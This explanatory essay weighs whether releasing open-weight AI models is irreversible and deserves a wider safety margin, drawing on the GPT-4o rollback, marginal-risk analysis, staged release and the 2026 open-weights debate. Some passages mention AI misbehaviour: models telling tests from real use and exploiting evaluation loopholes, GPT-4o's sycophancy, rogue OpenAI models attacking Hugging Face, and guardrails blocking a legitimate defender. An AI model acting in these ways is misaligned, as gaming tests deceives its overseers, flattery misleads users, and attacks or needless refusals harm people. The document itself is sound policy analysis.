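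A developer might want to stop anyone else from obtaining a model, or stop anyone from running the copies already supplied. It might only want to change how those copies behave, or it might want to undo the effects the model has already had.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour in ChatGPT with the rollback of April 2025, and ended its supply and use there with the shutdown of February 2026. But if the Reddit user had really invested $30,000 in selling excrement on a stick, neither step would have returned the money. The developer of an open-weight model can stop supplying it, but can end its use or change its behaviour only where the people who hold copies cooperate. Past effects are permanent in both cases, but a host can stop new ones from accumulating.

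Writers mean different things when they call open release irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button" because anyone can go on copying and sharing the weights. Tse and colleagues write that a developer can always publish a closed model later but can't close a published one. NTIA writes in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that nobody can "feasibly" reverse the release of weights, or of any other digital data.

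Supporters of open weights largely agree that release cannot be undone, but they draw different conclusions from it. In July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restricting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Copies of WizardLM-2, for example, remained available after Microsoft took the model down.

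### The argument in five steps

People seldom set the argument out in full, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Some serious flaws appear only after release.
2. A host can correct or withdraw its model.
3. Nobody can do so for every downloaded copy.
4. People will use the uncorrected copies enough to matter.
5. Nothing else limits the harm enough.

So a developer should require a wider safety margin before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model through an API. A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between the risk it estimates and the most it would accept, in case the estimate is wrong. Someone could accept this conclusion for one kind of fault and reject it for another, and it doesn't rule out open release.

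### Finding faults after release

GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed OpenAI's standard evaluations and a small trial, but users noticed the problem within days. NTIA gives a more general reason to expect such surprises. Tests measure a model's technical abilities, but they can't reveal everything people will do with it. Early enthusiasts for the Web thought it would bring people together and didn't foresee that it could also make them lonely.

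Better testing would catch more faults, but mainly those the developer thinks to look for. Tse and colleagues add that the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a good result is less reassuring.

A better objection from supporters of open weights is that publishing a model helps people find its faults. Microsoft and its co-signatories argue that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while a published one lets many researchers look for weaknesses. This is true, but finding a fault helps only the people whose copies are then fixed.

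Suppose a model has ten serious faults. If its weights are open, outsiders find eight, but the repairs reach a quarter of the model's use, which is equivalent to removing two faults. If its weights are closed, the host finds only four but repairs them for everyone, so the closed model does better. If repairs to the open model reached 60 per cent of its use, they would remove the equivalent of 4.8 faults, and the open model would do better. Nobody has good figures for how many faults are found or how far repairs reach, but the example shows that both matter. An open model used mostly through a few cooperative hosts could be safer than a closed one that few outsiders examine.

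### How reversible hosted models are

Hosted models are harder to reverse in practice than the argument suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to change pinned snapshots and normally give months of notice before retiring one. Other companies that sell the same model may retire it on their own schedules. A host can't retrieve answers that people have saved or retrain the models they have distilled from those answers. A thief might also take the weights, and a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one, while honest researchers can't study it.

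In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list the powers a developer keeps by hosting a model: monitoring, limiting use, cutting off access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The developer loses all of them for each copy that someone downloads. These powers help even when a closed model's defences fail. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning service, and note that a provider could detect such an attack and revoke access.

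Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that a host can switch off a model for every customer. But Anthropic was responding to a government order, and a provider may be slower to shut down a popular model on its own initiative. The argument therefore depends on hosts using this power, not just having it. OpenAI began rolling back its GPT-4o update within four days, which is decent evidence that a provider will act when a fault is obvious and embarrassing. It is much weaker evidence that a provider will act on a fault few customers notice.

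Technology might one day make downloaded copies easier to control. Tse and colleagues mention proposals to encrypt a model's weights so that it runs only after an authorised key unlocks it, but nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of the most capable models. If it worked, the developer could disable the copy by refusing the key. The clinic would then depend on the developer again, and avoiding that dependence is one of the main reasons to download a model.

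### Who still uses the faulty copies

Most people use whatever model their software provides. If the popular hosts and applications switch to a repaired version, much of the use may move without users deciding anything. Old models also fall out of use, as WizardLM-2 eventually did among OpenRouter's hosts. This can be slow, though, and months after DeepSeek improved R1, people were still downloading the original far more often than the new version.

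How much the remaining copies matter depends on the kind of harm. Some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose clinics use the faulty summariser on a million letters a month, and it leaves out an important allergy in one of every thousand, making 1,000 dangerous omissions a month. If clinics that handle nine-tenths of the letters switch to a repaired model, the number falls to about 100, so even an incomplete correction prevents most of the harm. Sycophancy is similar, since a flattering model does more damage the more people talk to it.

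Other harms may need only one copy. Suppose 20 people would use a particular model to attempt a biological attack, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. It stays at 18 per cent even if nine-tenths of ordinary users move to a safer model, because none of the 20 would switch. A takedown that prevented half of them from finding a copy would reduce it to about 10 per cent. That would help, but the people most likely to succeed are probably also the best at finding copies.

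Much ordinary crime falls between these cases. Security experts quoted by CyberScoop warn that low-level criminals, who previously lacked the skill or money for serious attacks, would be among those who benefit most from widely available AI tools. Many of them probably use whatever is easiest to find, so removing the popular copies could reduce the harm. But Tse and colleagues point out that a single skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have done so themselves.

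An old model can still be harmful, because people can build more capable software around its unchanged weights, for example by connecting the model to tools. But defences improve too, and criminals who have a choice will usually prefer a newer model. Old copies are therefore a serious concern mainly when the model could already help someone do great damage, or when so many people still depend on it that ordinary mistakes happen often.

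### Marginal risk

Even a dangerous model that nobody can recall adds little danger if people can do the same things without it. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and co-authors argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology.

NTIA counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater than the risk from the same kind of model with closed weights, greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and less capable AI, and greater than the risk from open models that people can already download. The last condition is there because release cannot be undone, so a rule against publishing weights works best on models that nobody has published yet.

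The choice of comparison matters because a host can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. OpenAI judged the risk of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with its closed model o3, and concluded that even a version trained for misuse performed worse than o3 overall in biology and cybersecurity. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT. If OpenAI eventually retires o3 everywhere, gpt-oss will still be available, and the comparison that made it look almost harmless will no longer hold. An open model is a more durable baseline for judging the next one, although critics of OpenAI's test objected to using open models this way because the baseline keeps moving.

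NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another. It also notes that someone with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In July 2024, NTIA believed that no model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet already did. That was a reasonable ground for caution about restrictions at the time, but it isn't enough to decide whether to restrict much more capable models.

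Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who gains access when a developer publishes a model and who would have got something similar anyway. In the paper's simplest mathematical model, each group acquires a substitute at its own constant rate λ, so its chance of having one by time T is 1 − e^(−λT). Publishing immediately raises the chance of access to 1, an increase of e^(−λT), which is larger for groups that find substitutes more slowly.

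Suppose that without the release, attackers would have a 50 per cent chance of obtaining an equivalent model within a year, and defenders a 20 per cent chance. Publishing the model raises both chances to 100 per cent, a gain of 50 percentage points for attackers and 80 for defenders. Withholding it would leave attackers more likely than defenders to have such a model. This is a strong argument for openness if, for example, a state's hackers can train or steal a model and a small hospital can't. If the attackers are amateurs and the defenders are governments, the figures are probably reversed.

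Commey does not treat extra access for defenders as proof that release is better, because opportunistic criminals, defenders who don't use the released model and irreversible losses can change the result. Commey compares controlled access, an early period for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is the best policy for some values of the assumptions in Commey's model. So marginal risk doesn't refute the argument for a wider margin, but it means a developer has to say which people a delay would hold back.

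### The case for permanence

The argument so far treats permanence as a cost. For many users of open weights, it is the main attraction.

Researchers need to repeat one another's experiments. Van der Weijden and colleagues had to use open-weight models to study subliminal learning because OpenAI had stopped offering the fine-tuning that the original experiments used. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights. A saved copy lets scientists test claims about a model years later, including claims that it is dangerous.

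A downloaded model also protects its users from the provider's decisions. People who loved GPT-4o had 15 days' notice before they lost it, and Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of an order from Washington. No provider can withdraw the clinic's copy in this way. And because the provider cannot change that copy remotely, even to repair it, it also cannot damage it with a bad update, as OpenAI did to everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

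A developer can sometimes provide this kind of independence without publishing the weights worldwide. It could license them privately to hospitals and require the hospitals to install fixes. But a small clinic may not be able to negotiate such a licence, and a developer that can demand an update can probably also end the licence.

Defenders have made a similar case since July 2026, when rogue OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Fable's guardrails could not identify Hugging Face as the defender. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and Jernite said it contained the attack "very quickly".

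This is Hugging Face's own account, and the company has an interest in open models because it distributes them. Providers could also approve trusted defenders in advance so that safeguards don't block their work, but that would have done little to help a company already under attack without such approval. The episode also shows that keeping weights closed doesn't guarantee safety, since the attacking models were OpenAI's own. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because successful attackers rarely disclose which model they used.

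### The value of waiting

Because the benefits and harms of publication both last, a developer has to decide whether to publish now or learn more first. Economists have studied this problem since at least 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered development projects that might permanently damage the environment.

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir this year or next. If it waits, it loses a year's water but may learn that the valley contains a rare species, a discovery that would come too late after flooding. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when flooding now looks slightly better on what is known. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes that the economist Conrad later equated it with the expected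 value of information, or how much a decision-maker should expect to gain from what it might learn.

The same reasoning applies to open weights, although publishing a model also creates options for other people. The developer can no longer keep the model private, but they may find uses for it that the developer never imagined. The 2016 paper finds a similar effect with research facilities, whose unforeseen discoveries count in favour of building them.

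A simple example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a model produces a benefit of 10 if its developer publishes it at once, and 7 if the developer runs a hosted trial first, because some people get the model later. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would cause harm of L. The trial would reveal the flaw and limit the harm to 5 per cent of L.

- Publishing at once is worth 10 − 0.1L on average.
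- Staging the release is worth 7 − (0.1 × 0.05)L, or 7 − 0.005L.

Staging is better when 0.095L is more than 3, so L must exceed about 32. The flaw has to do roughly three times as much harm as the model does good.

| Cost of the flaw (L) | Publish at once | Stage the release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 6.95 |
| 32 | 6.8 | 6.84 |
| 100 | 0 | 6.5 |

The value of staging depends on how likely the trial is to find the flaw. If the chance is even, staging is better than publishing at once only when L exceeds about 63. If the trial would certainly miss the flaw, staging is worth 7 − 0.1L, which is 3 less than publishing at once, however severe the flaw. A developer that never compares summaries with the original letters therefore won't find allergy errors through a long trial of the clinic's model.

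For the same reason, a large L is not enough to justify a trial. A flaw that helps people build weapons might lead to thousands of deaths, but ordinary use during the trial is unlikely to reveal it. Waiting can still help if the developer uses the time to run tests that imitate an attacker, or if defenders use it to prepare.

If a rival has already published a similar model, the marginal risk of release is lower, but this weakens the case for waiting only if the rival's model replaces more of the harm than of the benefit. If that model would cause four-fifths of the same harm, only a fifth of L is at stake. But it probably provides much of the benefit too. If it provides four-fifths of the benefit, both sides of the comparison shrink equally and the threshold stays at about 32.

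*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, explains that a delay preserves an option only if the person waiting has a real decision to make at the end of it. A developer that has already promised to publish on a certain date, whatever the trial finds, has no such decision left, so waiting only postpones the release. The paper also distinguishes waiting from piloting, because a company that only waits can watch the technology improve but learns nothing about how it would work in its own organisation. A developer that keeps its model unused for six months likewise learns little about that model's faults.

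Commercial pressure may lead developers to release models too early. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a company chooses in each period whether to publish its model irrevocably or keep it closed and decide again later. A closed model earns money from the API, but a strong open competitor can reduce those earnings and make publication more attractive, without making the company's own model any safer. The company weighs its profits, but most of L may fall on people who are not its customers.

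### How wide the margin should be

Several recent proposals try to turn irreversibility into a rule for developers. Tse and colleagues recommend that a developer treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. If a host's safeguards stop nine in ten attempts at misuse, a published model whose users can remove its safeguards does as much harm as a hosted model that helps each criminal ten times as much. The developer should therefore judge the published model by what a skilled, well-funded attacker could turn it into.

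The proposed framework has four considerations for setting the threshold: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable later if defences improve. Depending on the result, the developer publishes the weights, restricts or stages their release, or holds them back. If the developer discovers after publication that the model belongs in the most dangerous category, the framework has no way to move it there, and responsibility passes to hosts, platforms and other defenders.

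This is a sensible way to think about the margin, but it doesn't say how large the margin should be. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each consideration, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model. Their framework also applies stricter checks to models that match or exceed the best closed ones, so a model of a given capability can face looser checks as closed models improve. The framework's fixed limits on unacceptable outcomes and its call to review the combined effect of successive releases partly guard against this.

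Toh and Jain would leave less of the decision to developers. They recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign each AI system to one of three tiers based on its abilities, its autonomy, where people use it and its safety record. Systems for learning could have open weights, those for research would have controls that tighten as they become more capable, and the public could not download the most capable systems at all.

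Under one of their rules, a system whose safeguards people can remove receives the narrowest access its tier permits, or moves up a tier until its developer provides better evidence. Hossain and colleagues found that all 21 open-weight models they tested failed badly under at least one attack. If regulators applied the rule strictly, few of today's research models could qualify for broad release.

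Özcan and colleagues also favour tiers, and would allow the release of an advanced model only with credible evidence that people can manage its risks. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. That is fair, because evidence of harm may arrive only after the weights are released, when the developer can no longer act on it. But a rule that demands strong evidence of safety could also keep a useful model closed indefinitely, denying people its weights even if it were harmless.

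These proposals are most convincing for abilities that one determined person could use to cause a disaster. They fit sycophancy poorly because it does harm in ordinary use. For such faults, the margin might be a longer hosted trial before release.

### The government's position and the July 2026 letter

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that asked for advice on open weights. After receiving 332 public comments, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised in July 2024 against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, or to conclude that they would never be justified. It recommended that the government collect evidence about new models, compare them with agreed warning signs, and keep the option to restrict future releases.

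NTIA was in effect arguing that there is value in waiting to regulate. A government that postpones a rule can still introduce it later, and a hasty rule could drive researchers and investment abroad. But waiting loses some of its value each time a developer publishes a more capable model, since the rule would come too late for that model. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a model's release.

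Its plan therefore depended on good monitoring. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had commissioned the advice and required developers of advanced models to report to the government. According to Özcan and colleagues, the US that July had voluntary guidance but no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models. The government could still act later, but without the required reports it had one less source of information about when to do so.

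The debate returned in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it suspected of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published their letter supporting open-weight models (Ergocun, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, 2026). Microsoft says more than 270 have since signed.

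Microsoft and the other signatories argue that open weights increase competition and let customers control their own data. They see dependence on a few closed models as a danger in itself, because each is a single point of failure, and they think defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard works well for something a company can recall, but for weights it means acting only after some harm has occurred, when the copies that caused it are out of reach.

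OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

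Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Software defenders can sometimes respond within hours, so his example is consistent with Hugging Face's experience, but it suggests that evidence from cybersecurity is little help in deciding whether to publish a model that is good at biology.

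Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a cheap open competitor could take its customers. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and several other signatories earn money from hosting them. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims. The admission that developers cannot control released weights is more credible because it comes from companies that would benefit from denying it.

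Amodei instead proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangers in cybersecurity and biology and for problems with their behaviour. He would use the results to judge whether open models pose a greater risk, and he mentions research on training models in separable parts as one way to make them safer. Tse and colleagues describe similar work that could let a developer publish a model without the part containing a dangerous ability, but they note that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

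Testing before release can reveal harm while the developer can still keep the weights private, which the letter's standard can't do. It wouldn't catch everything, and Amodei doesn't explain how much better an open model's results should be than a closed one's, which the safety margin is supposed to determine. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. Z.AI helped write a framework that sets lower danger thresholds for open models, which is a small sign that he may be right, though Z.AI is free to ignore it.
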